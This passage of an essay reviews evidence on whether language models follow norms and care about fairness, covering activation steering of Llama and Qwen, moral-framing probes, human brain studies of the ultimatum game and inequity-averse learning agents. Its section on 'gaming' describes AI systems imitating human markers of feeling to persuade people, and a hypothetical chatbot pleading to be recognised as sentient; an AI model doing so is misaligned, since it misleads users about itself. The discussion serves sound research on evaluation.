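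Another study shows that steering can affect the form of an answer more than its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of behaviour that is taboo, normal or expected in various settings. They built steering directions from questions in which A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the directions. Steering towards "expected" should now favour the new letter for "expected" if the direction represents the norm, but still favour C if it represents the letter.

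Steering shifted preference toward the original letter more than toward the intended label in all five new assignments of letters to labels. In one of them, preference for the original letter rose by 3.00 on the researchers' scale, while preference for the intended label fell by 0.33. Both effects were 4.63 under the original assignment, so an ordinary test would have looked like a complete success. A component with 15.4 per cent of the direction's squared length produced 96.3 per cent of the letter effect.

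This doesn't discredit all steering, because steering followed the meaning more than the letter when Gao and colleagues used another dataset, which labels everyday actions as bad, OK or good. However, they steered middle layers in that experiment and later layers in the first, where the letter effect appeared mainly in later layers, so depth may explain part of the difference. For a money game, the equivalent check would keep the steering direction fixed and change which number counts as the fair answer.

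### Fairness or the character of a generous person

A more basic problem is that the contrast came from words that assign Llama a character. The features may therefore help it play a generous or selfish person, as the role-play view of chatbots would suggest, but have little to do with how it behaves when the prompt assigns no character. Steering under the neutral prompt doesn't settle this, because adding the direction may have the same effect as putting the word "generous" back into the prompt.

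Zhang and colleagues showed that changing the selected features is enough to change Llama's choice, but they did not show that Llama depends on those features when it gives 46.4 per cent without being told to be generous. We would learn more by testing this, for example by switching off the features under the neutral prompt and seeing whether giving falls. Negative steering isn't quite the same test, because it pushes the model towards the selfish character instead of removing whatever normally makes it give.

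On average, the model gave nearly the same amount with the neutral prompt as with the generous one, so most of the difference between the generous and selfish characters was between selfishness and the model's default. A direction built from this difference may reflect how the model plays a selfish person more than why it is usually generous.

### Sounding generous and giving more

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, avoided some of these problems by deriving their directions from text outside the games. They studied Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas about topics such as charitable giving, helping colleagues and volunteering. Qwen answered each one under several instructions, half encouraging altruism and half self-interest. The researchers then averaged the difference in activations between the altruistic and the self-interested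 answers. Most of this text is advice about what to do, so the resulting direction probably isn't just a preference for the number 50.

Adding this direction at one layer, with k at 3, raised Qwen's average gift in the dictator game from $15 to $55 out of $100. Llama's results didn't show whether steering affected generosity or fairness, but Qwen's average gift of more than half looks like generosity, because a dictator who only wanted equal shares would give $50.

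Steering toward selfishness worked less well. Qwen became slightly more selfish down to a k of −2, but below that its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. Strong steering in either direction also made its answers less coherent, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of a single scale. Qwen's default answers resembled those it gave under selfish instructions, whereas Llama's resembled the generous ones. The direction that researchers label altruism may therefore differ considerably between models.

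Steering also changed the reasons the model gave. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared about 1.5 times per answer with k at −3 and almost never with k at 3. The word "kind" appeared about 1.1 times per answer with k at 3 and almost never without steering. The model's choices didn't always change as much as its wording, though a reader of these answers might well conclude that its values had changed.

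In Sun and Zhang's Apology Game, the model has caused another player to lose $100 and decides how much compensation to pay. As k rose from 0 to 5, its answer's altruism rating tripled, while the amount it paid rose by only half. A rating and a sum of money are on different scales, so they needn't grow at the same rate. A k of 5 is also in the range where answers were becoming less coherent. The comparison suggests that steering changed what the model said more than what it did, but it doesn't measure by how much.

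In a clearer case, the model's words became more forgiving while its choices became less so. Sun and Zhang built a second direction for forgiveness and tested it in a trust game with a partner who had kept everything the last time. As they increased the steering strength k, another model rated Qwen's answers as more forgiving, but Qwen sent less money. With strong steering, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended a cautious sum of around $30. When Qwen could pay $5 to make a player who had taken too much lose $15, its answers were again rated as more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving.

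Sun and Zhang used GPT-4.1-mini both to select the answers from which they built each direction and to rate the steered answers. A direction built this way could partly be a direction for writing text that GPT-4.1-mini rates as altruistic or forgiving, which would explain why the ratings rose more reliably than the behaviour did. The dollar amounts are better evidence, although GPT-4.1-mini was also used for the simpler task of extracting them from the answers.

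### The model's own conduct and its expectations of others

Sun and Zhang also studied the model's predictions about other players, which are relevant to norms because, on Bicchieri's account, a norm follower's preference to comply depends on expectations. They rewrote the games so that the model had to predict how much another player would give it, and built new directions from prompts about how generous or forgiving other people are. These directions changed the model's predictions more than the directions for its own conduct did, so the two sets of directions are at least partly distinct.

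A model would need a separation like this to follow a norm in Bicchieri's sense. If it had a single direction for "generosity", we couldn't change what it expected of others without directly changing its own conduct too. But the separation alone doesn't show that the model's expectations affect what it does. To test this, researchers could steer only the expectations and measure how much the model itself gives. If it gave less when it expected others to give less, that would be some evidence of a conditional preference.

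Even that result would concern only empirical expectations, which are about what other players will do. To study normative expectations, researchers would need to find another direction for what others approve of and check that it wasn't just a direction for following instructions.

### Looking for rules and violations in activations

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked more directly for a model's responses to norms. Shi asked two questions about each of a set of everyday moral scenarios. One named a social rule and asked whether the action was acceptable given that rule, and the other asked whether it was acceptable considering the outcomes for those involved. The correct answer was "acceptable" for half of the questions and "unacceptable" for the other half. This design makes it possible to separate how a question is framed from its correct answer.

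In small models from Alibaba, Mistral and Meta, Shi found one direction that separated the two ways of asking and another that separated the two verdicts. The directions were almost unrelated, with a correlation below 0.04 in every model. The second comes closer to representing norm violation, because it distinguishes actions that people label unacceptable from those they label acceptable.

A simple classifier trained on the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B correctly identified the verdict for every new item in the main test, while the model's own answers were right only about 61 per cent of the time. The model may have information about what is acceptable that it fails to use when answering. Alternatively, something in the wording of the items may reveal the verdict.

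Shi checked the first direction for the same kind of problem. The classifier for the way of asking was also perfect on questions built from the original templates, but on 32 questions that Shi wrote from scratch, it got 19 right (59.4 per cent), which is not reliably better than guessing. A program that only looked for chosen keywords scored 75 per cent. The direction may therefore reflect phrases such as "given the social rule" more than any distinction between reasoning from rules and reasoning from outcomes.

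Steering along the first direction changed the models' judgements considerably. Random directions of the same length also changed them, by a little under half as much in one comparison, which shows why researchers need such controls. Shi claims only that the models are sensitive to how a moral question is framed, and explicitly does not claim that they reason from norms they have made their own. This seems right, because even a perfect representation of "unacceptable" would only show that a model can classify violations, as a person can recognise violations of the rules of a religion she doesn't belong to.

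All of these studies used models with at most 13 billion parameters. A direction found in one of those models may not exist in a leading model of 2026, or may have different effects there.

### What happens in people's brains

Brain research has similarly moved from finding activity that accompanies a choice to changing that activity. In the first brain-imaging study of the ultimatum game, *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned 19 people as they responded to offers to split $10. The researchers had fixed all the offers in advance, but some seemed to come from people the participants had met beforehand, and others came from a computer. Participants rejected about half of the $2 offers and 60 per cent of the $1 offers that seemed to come from people, and rejected the same offers significantly less often when they came from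 a computer.

Unfair offers from people produced more activity than fair ones in the anterior insula, a region associated with pain, disgust and anger. Activity was higher for offers of $1 than of $2. It was also higher when an unfair offer came from a person than when it came from the computer, so the response depended on more than the amount of money. Participants with a stronger response also rejected more unfair offers.

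But the insula also responds to hunger and thirst, so its activity alone doesn't show that somebody feels insulted. Researchers face a similar problem when they interpret a model feature that promotes the word "equal". The imaging results are also correlations, which can mislead us about what a brain region does.

The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in self-control, was more active during unfair offers. Sanfey and colleagues suggested that it kept people focused on making money and so made them more likely to accept. If that were right, disrupting the region should lead people to reject more offers.

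Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2006), in *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex*, found the opposite. They applied magnetic pulses for 15 minutes to the right side of this region in one group and the left side in another, and gave a third group a sham treatment. The pulses reduce activity in the stimulated area for a while afterwards. The 52 participants then accepted or rejected offers of a share of 20 Swiss francs. They accepted the lowest offer, 4 francs, 44.7 per cent of the time after stimulation on the right, 14.7 per cent after stimulation on the left and 9.3 per cent after the sham treatment.

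Disrupting the region on the right made people less likely to act on a judgement of unfairness but did not remove the judgement, since all three groups still rated the 4-franc offer as very unfair. When a computer generated the offers at random, acceptance did not differ significantly between the groups, so the effect seems to depend on having a person to punish. Knoch and colleagues concluded that the region helps people override self-interest. Later work with a different kind of brain stimulation found a conflicting pattern, so the region's exact role is still uncertain.

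Other studies have varied who is treated unfairly and what a rejection does. The review *Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies* reports that the insula also responds when participants play on behalf of someone else who gets an unfair offer. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* compared the ultimatum game with the impunity game, in which a rejection costs only the responder. The insula was active in both games when people received and rejected unfair offers. The frontal region was more active for rejections than for acceptances only in the ultimatum game, where rejecting an offer punishes the proposer. *Lesion evidence for a causal role of the insula* provides evidence from brain damage that the insula contributes to inequity aversion.

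The human evidence supports a functional claim about people more strongly than the steering studies support one about models. People show a response that varies with the degree of unfairness, extends to unfair treatment of others, and predicts rejection. An intervention also changed their conduct without changing their judgement of fairness. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sun and Zhang tested whether activity along their altruism directions changes when the model receives an unfair offer. They could test this without steering, by varying the size of the offer, who receives it, and whether a person or a random draw produced it.

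It would also be useful to ask steered models how fair an offer is, as Knoch and colleagues asked their participants. Suppressing a brain region changed the participants' behaviour but not their judgement of fairness. In Qwen, steering sometimes changed the language more than the behaviour, or in the opposite direction. This difference doesn't prove that models lack anything like a sense of fairness, because adding a direction built from altruistic text is very different from suppressing a brain region. Switching off features that are normally active would be a closer comparison.

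The evidence here gives even less support to the claim that AI systems and people share the same mechanism. Zhang and colleagues found that the fairness features in Llama were mostly active in deliberative tasks, and they compare this with theories that people need self-control to behave generously. Knoch's result fits those theories. But Zhang and colleagues classified the features by comparing their activity on different sets of questions, and the experiment doesn't show one process holding back another. They also warn that the labels don't establish a humanlike process.

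Features connected with emotional language don't seem to drive generosity in the dictator game, at least in the model that Zhang and colleagues studied. Many of the features they selected promoted unpleasant words such as "hate" and "sad", and they suggest that these features might be related to avoiding guilt. But swapping the values of the features that promoted emotional words had little effect on giving. This result is weak evidence about other models or games, and a feature that makes "sad" more likely isn't necessarily anything like sadness.

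### Agents built to dislike inequality

In one kind of artificial agent, we know where the aversion to inequity came from, because researchers put it into the reward. For Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, the agents were neural networks that learned simple video games by trial and error. Like the agents in the berry game, they had not learned from text. Their reward followed the Fehr–Schmidt formula, extended to N players:

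U_i = r_i − (α/(N − 1))·Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − (β/(N − 1))·Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Here r_i is what agent i earns, and each sum runs over all the other agents. As before, α is the weight on being behind and β is the weight on being ahead. Because agents in a video game earn rewards at different moments, the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards counted for less.

In the game Cleanup, five agents collect apples, which grow only if one of them leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Each agent does better by letting the others clean. Agents with an ordinary selfish reward failed to cooperate. When all five were also penalized for being ahead of the others, two consistently cleaned and the group collected far more apples. A penalty for being behind did not help in this game, because fining agents that don't clean does little to encourage cleaning.

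Disliking being behind did help in a game called Harvest, where apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many in one area. Agents could pay 1 point to fine another agent 50 points. Even if only one agent out of five disliked being behind, it could make the others pick more sustainably by fining those that took too much. But the group lost many points to fines, as groups of people also do in some experiments with punishment.

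Hughes and colleagues also built small versions of the dictator game. In one, an agent could press a button to send its remaining apples to an agent in another room. Agents with a selfish reward never pressed it, but agents whose reward was reduced when they were ahead did, even though they lost apples. In another version, the poorer agent could destroy the richer one's remaining apples without gaining any itself. Agents whose reward was reduced when they were behind did so.

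We would expect this from inequity aversion, and it shows that such behaviour can arise without human text or anything like human anger. It doesn't show norm-following, because the agents' dislike of inequality was a fixed part of the reward and did not depend on what others expected or approved of. That dislike also left the agents open to exploitation, and those that disliked being ahead kept up cooperation only when most or all of the group shared that dislike.

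Even here, we can't tell everything an agent has learned just by knowing its reward. An agent in Cleanup might compare its earnings with the others' and clean when it is ahead. Or it might simply have learned to clean whenever the water is dirty, because doing so usually reduced the penalty during training. Both agents would earn much the same reward, but only the first would have an internal state that tracks inequality.

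These agents would therefore be a useful test for the methods researchers have applied to Llama and Qwen. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see the others' running totals, so researchers could change those totals without changing how dirty the water is. If an agent cleans because it is ahead, it should stop when researchers raise the others' totals to match its own, and something in its activations should change as well.

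## How to weigh the three kinds of evidence

Researchers who build an agent to dislike inequality know what they put into it, but with a language model they have to infer the trait from evidence. Behavioural experiments vary a situation and record what the model chooses. Mechanistic studies read or change the model's activations. The comparative approach, taken from research on animals, adds a control for each simpler explanation.

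| Approach | Claim it can support | Rival explanation it handles best | Main blind spot | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The behavioural claim, within the range tested | A fixed habit, such as always answering "half" | Different processes can produce the same choices | Low: many cheap queries, plus human data |
| Mechanistic | The functional claim | Words about fairness with no internal state that affects choices | A feature may carry a label or a number instead of the trait | High: access to the parameters, computing power and specialist skill |
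| Comparative | A behavioural claim about which part of the situation matters | A simpler reaction, such as disappointment | The model may have read about the controls | Moderate: new controls, run on people as well |

No approach makes the others unnecessary. For example, a network can have an ability that doesn't show in its behaviour. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that learned a general method for a kind of addition but still did badly on new sums for a while, because previously memorised answers interfered. Researchers found the method by looking at the networks' internal computations.

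The comparative approach can also reveal a hidden ability by fitting the test to the subject. Language models often fail at sums with large numbers. Voudouris and colleagues trace many of these failures to the way models take in text, which groups common strings such as "100" into single units. A model given 100100100 + 999999 therefore doesn't get the separate digits that a person would line up. Models do much better when researchers reduce this problem.

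### How far one result should move us

A result supports a trait only as far as the trait predicts it better than the rival explanation does. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(result | trait) / P(result | rival)

The top line is the probability of the result if the model has the trait, and the bottom line is its probability if the rival is true. To update a belief, multiply the odds by this ratio:

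odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 mean that the two explanations are equally probable, and odds of 3 mean a probability of 3/4.

Suppose we are testing for norm-following, the only rival explanation is recall of text about how people behave, and we start by treating the two as equally likely. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Result | Probability given the trait | Probability given recall | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the trait afterwards |
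|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model rejects low offers | 90% | 80% | about 1.1 | 53% |
| The model learns an arbitrary norm from sanctions | 70% | 10% | 7 | 87.5% |

A model's rejection of low offers is much weaker evidence of norm-following than its learning the arbitrary norm, because a model that only recalled text would probably reject low offers too. This is true even though a norm-follower is more likely to reject low offers than to learn the arbitrary norm. It is easy to overlook the recall explanation when asking only whether a fair-minded agent would have acted as the model did.

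Failures also lower the probability that a model is a norm-follower. Accepting low offers has a ratio of 10/20, which would lower the probability from 50 to 33 per cent. Failing to learn the norm has a ratio of 30/90, which would lower it from 50 to 25 per cent. This second drop isn't larger because a norm-follower might fail for another reason, such as a prompt that never mentions that the group has norms.

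Repeating a weak test with new wording does little to distinguish the trait from recall, because the results aren't independent. A model that recalls that people refuse stingy offers will recall it in the next wording too. Once it has refused the first offer in an ultimatum game, another refusal might be 98 per cent likely given the trait and 97 per cent likely given recall, a ratio of about 1.01. Nine more refusals would then raise the probability of the trait only from 53 to 55 per cent. If all ten results were independent, each with a ratio of 1.125, they would raise it to about 76 per cent. New wording is more useful for testing whether the model has memorised one particular prompt.

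The conclusion also depends on the probability we start with. Someone who gave the trait a probability of 10 per cent would reach only 44 per cent after the model learned the norm. It depends, too, on which rival explanations we consider. The newcomers that copied everything in their group, including its habits, would often have passed a simple test of norm learning. If such a mimic would pass 60 per cent of the time, the ratio against mimicry is only 70/60, or about 1.2, so a result that is strong evidence against recall can still be weak evidence against copying.

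Real experiments don't come with these probabilities. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a much larger model of this kind to assess whether AI systems are conscious. Their results for current language models ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how they read the evidence and which theories they favoured. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions and is not an estimate. The calculation seems most useful before an experiment, because researchers must then write down what the rival predicts. If they can't think of a result that the rival makes less likely, they should probably design a different experiment.

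### The gaming problem

In the example, recall predicts rejection so well because people have written so much about unfair offers. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, philosophers who study animal minds, discuss a general form of this difficulty in an essay about sentience, the capacity to feel, on York University's news site, YFile (2023). Scientists look for sentience in animals through markers such as nursing a wound, or giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus once it becomes severe enough. Such evidence has changed opinions about octopuses, crabs and lobsters, which UK law now recognises as sentient.

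A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing which descriptions of feelings people find believable, whereas a crab that nurses its wound hasn't learned from human writing that this persuades people. Andrews and Birch call it gaming when a system without feelings uses human-generated data to mimic behaviour that would persuade people it has them. The system needn't intend to deceive anyone. One of their examples is a robotic patient that researchers at Imperial College London built for training doctors. It responds to pressure with a pained expression, which is no evidence that the robot is in pain, though the same expression would be good evidence of pain in a person.

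They also imagine a chatbot that pleads to be recognised as sentient when asked for an advertisement for a soldering iron. This would be disturbing, but they point out that their own essay, which contains the plea, would soon be in the training data.

Gaming raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a system without the trait shows the marker. Andrews and Birch conclude that a marker loses its evidential value once a system can game it. This is slightly too strong as a general rule, because the ratio falls to 1 only if a system without the trait is as likely to show the marker as one with it. But the ratio may well come close to 1 for a chatbot's remarks about its feelings.

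How far the argument applies to fairness and norms depends on the claim. It doesn't affect the behavioural claim, and it only slightly weakens claims of normative competence, at least if the test uses norms the system has never met. To imitate a newcomer who picks up whatever norm a group enforces, a system would have to work out what that norm is, which is most of the ability. The argument most weakens functional claims that rest on behaviour, such as the claim that a model refuses $2 because something in it works like a sense of unfairness. People have often described that reaction, so a model could imitate it.

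One reply is to use tests that the training data can't have covered, and tests of arbitrary norms are the best example so far. Any published test can enter later training data, but researchers can keep inventing new norms. Even if a model has learned from its training data that silence may signal a broken norm, it still has to work out which norm it broke.

Another reply is to restrict the training data. A developer could remove every description of the ultimatum game before training a model, then see whether the model still refuses low offers. That would be a good test of whether it was recalling experiments, but it wouldn't show that the model had developed a concern for fairness independently of human writing. Fairness also appears in novels, court reports and accounts of family quarrels, and removing every text that involves it would leave very little. Training a large model from scratch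 is also expensive, so researchers would probably have to test small ones.

Andrews and Birch want to look for deep features of a system's architecture that it cannot game. It is hard to know which features to look for, because theories of consciousness rest mainly on evidence from humans, which doesn't show which features are essential and which just happen to be how humans work. Andrews and Birch suggest studying animals in which sentience may have evolved separately, such as octopuses and crabs, to see which features recur. Birch, interviewed for IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, does not claim to have the solution.

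This approach is even harder to apply to fairness. The pooled animal data showed little sign of inequity aversion in monkeys, let alone in distantly related species, so we have no well-established second case to compare with the human one.

Internal evidence can still help with narrower questions. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters more than a hundred questions about consciousness and subjective experience. The models consistently denied being sentient. Classifiers trained on the models' activations, and designed to detect what a model believes rather than what it outputs, gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. Researchers could check a model's claim to value fairness in the same way. But this would test only whether the claim is sincere, in a functional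 sense, and not whether it is true, because a model could have learned a false belief about itself from text.

### How alike two processes have to be

Even if researchers knew exactly how Mistral came to refuse $2, they would still have to decide whether that process was similar enough to a person's to count as the same trait. At the broadest level of description, both refuse low offers. At a more detailed level, both might represent the two shares, compare them, and become more likely to refuse as the gap grows. At a still more detailed level, a person's refusal involves activity in the insula, which no language model has.

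Millière and Rathkopf object to building such physical details into the definition of an ability. If sensitivity to fairness required neurons, we would know without running any experiments that Mistral lacked it. They prefer to use human abilities as what the philosopher Ali Boyle calls "investigative kinds", so that the human case guides the search but doesn't set conditions that every other case must meet.

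Chandaria and colleagues offer a way to choose the level at which to describe a trait. They distinguish five levels of description for a system: its behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, its organisation as a living organism, and its interaction with an environment. They include a level if the trait depends on it according to some serious theory, and if descriptions at the next coarser level can't express what that theory relies on. They developed this method for consciousness, but it can be applied to norms. Bicchieri explains norms through expectations and conditional preferences, which suggests the level of computation. Browning and LeCun's argument about shame and reputation seems to concern the levels of the living organism and its interaction with an environment. Some of the disagreement about whether models follow norms is therefore about which level the trait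 depends on, and more data about models won't settle that part.

Because people vary, a description of how humans respond to norms and fairness has to be fairly general. Young children may mind getting less than someone else before they mind getting more, and societies differ over what is appropriate on a bus. If "sensitivity to fairness" meant refusing offers below 20 per cent, many people wouldn't have it. A description that covers children and adults in different societies might be that a person's choices depend on how her share compares with others' and on what people around her expect.

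Results within the human range are not enough, though, to show that a model responds as people do. A model could fall within that range on every measure and still show a combination of results that no person shows. The larger Llama model's average offer, for instance, looked human only because very large and very small offers balanced out. Researchers should therefore compare the pattern of choices across conditions, and compare models with individual people as well as with the average person.

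The right level of detail also depends on why we are making the attribution. Burden argues that the point of evaluating an AI system is to predict how it will behave outside the test. To predict whether a purchasing agent will respect an unfamiliar rule, it helps to know how its choices depend on the rule, the penalty and the possible savings, but not whether any part of it resembles a human insula.

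### Published standards and their disagreements

Researchers worried that psychological terms were being used too freely in AI even before chatbots became popular. In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) see little risk in words such as "memory", which has a separate technical meaning in computing, or "learning", which is broad enough to cover machines. They ask for more caution with "rich psychological concepts" such as agency, perception and theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others). Psychologists already disagree about when these concepts apply to animals, and AI researchers should meet the same standards of evidence.

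Shevlin and Halina's example is ToMnet, a 2018 system that learned, by watching other agents, to predict how simple agents would move. It passed a version of a classic test of whether someone understands that another person has a false belief. Psychologists would describe it as reading behaviour, not attributing beliefs. Shevlin and Halina consider the result valuable because it showed that a system could pass the test without attributing beliefs.

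They also argue that knowing how a machine arrives at an output doesn't by itself justify using a psychological term, because researchers still dispute what underlies the same capacity in people. For now, they write, detailed behavioural measures are the only reliable test. This is hard to reconcile with Andrews and Birch, who distrust behavioural markers in AI, or with Chandaria and colleagues, whose model gives more weight to evidence about a system's finer organisation than to surface behaviour. Shevlin also co-wrote that later paper. The difference may partly be due to the systems of 2019 being much less able to imitate people in conversation. Internal evidence seems more useful for choosing between two explanations stated in advance than for showing that a human term fits.

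In 2026 Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a more detailed standard in *Nature*, a roadmap for evaluating moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. This resembles the distinction between norm-conforming behaviour and norm-following.

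The roadmap raises three challenges, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also summarises:

- The facsimile problem is that a model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case. Haas and colleagues call for new questions designed to defeat this, including one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother.
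- Moral multidimensionality means that many considerations interact. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, whereas it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. A good test changes both kinds of detail and checks that only the relevant ones affect the answer.
- Pluralism is the problem that moral standards differ between cultures and areas of life, while a model can answer from several incompatible points of view. Haas and colleagues think this may require an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

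They also recommend repeating each scenario with different wording and formats, because models sometimes give opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. This is consistent with the example about repeated ultimatum games, since inconsistent answers can count heavily against the trait even though consistent ones add little support for it.

Some related proposals use only part of this design. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model identifies the same moral features in a case after changes that shouldn't matter morally. This avoids relying on another language model to judge each answer. But a model that listed the same features for every case would pass, so the test also needs changes that should matter.

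Researchers disagree about whether AI systems should be measured against humans. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models and people identify and weigh what matters in a case. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) instead proposes measuring competence through structural conditions, before deciding which values a system should have. Testing the claim that an AI system shares a human trait requires a comparison with humans. Structural conditions seem better suited to testing whether a system has stable commitments of any kind, including ones that no human group holds.

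Researchers also disagree about what to score. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue for judging the quality of a model's reasoning as well as the accuracy of its verdicts. That would catch a model that reaches the right answer for a silly reason. However, a model's written reasons may not be what produced its verdict, and a model can imitate good reasoning as well as good verdicts, so the facsimile problem remains. *Position* (2026) criticizes evaluations for concentrating on whether models share human moral priorities and neglecting whether models can determine what those priorities require in practice.

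The term "moral competence" has a weaker and a stronger sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* uses it in the weaker sense, to mean identifying relevant considerations and making appropriate judgements. It notes that a stronger sense also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and holds that current models lack these. A test of competence in the weaker sense can't establish the claim of standing.

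Shevlin and Halina suggest that AI systems may sometimes need psychological terms of their own. They compare such terms with "implicit bias", which psychologists coined and many people now use in ordinary conversation. A new term might suit the models that punished a dictator for taking one extra point about as readily as for taking five. Calling these models "sensitive to fairness" suggests that they respond to how unfair a division is, but "insensitive" hides how consistently they react to any departure from equality.
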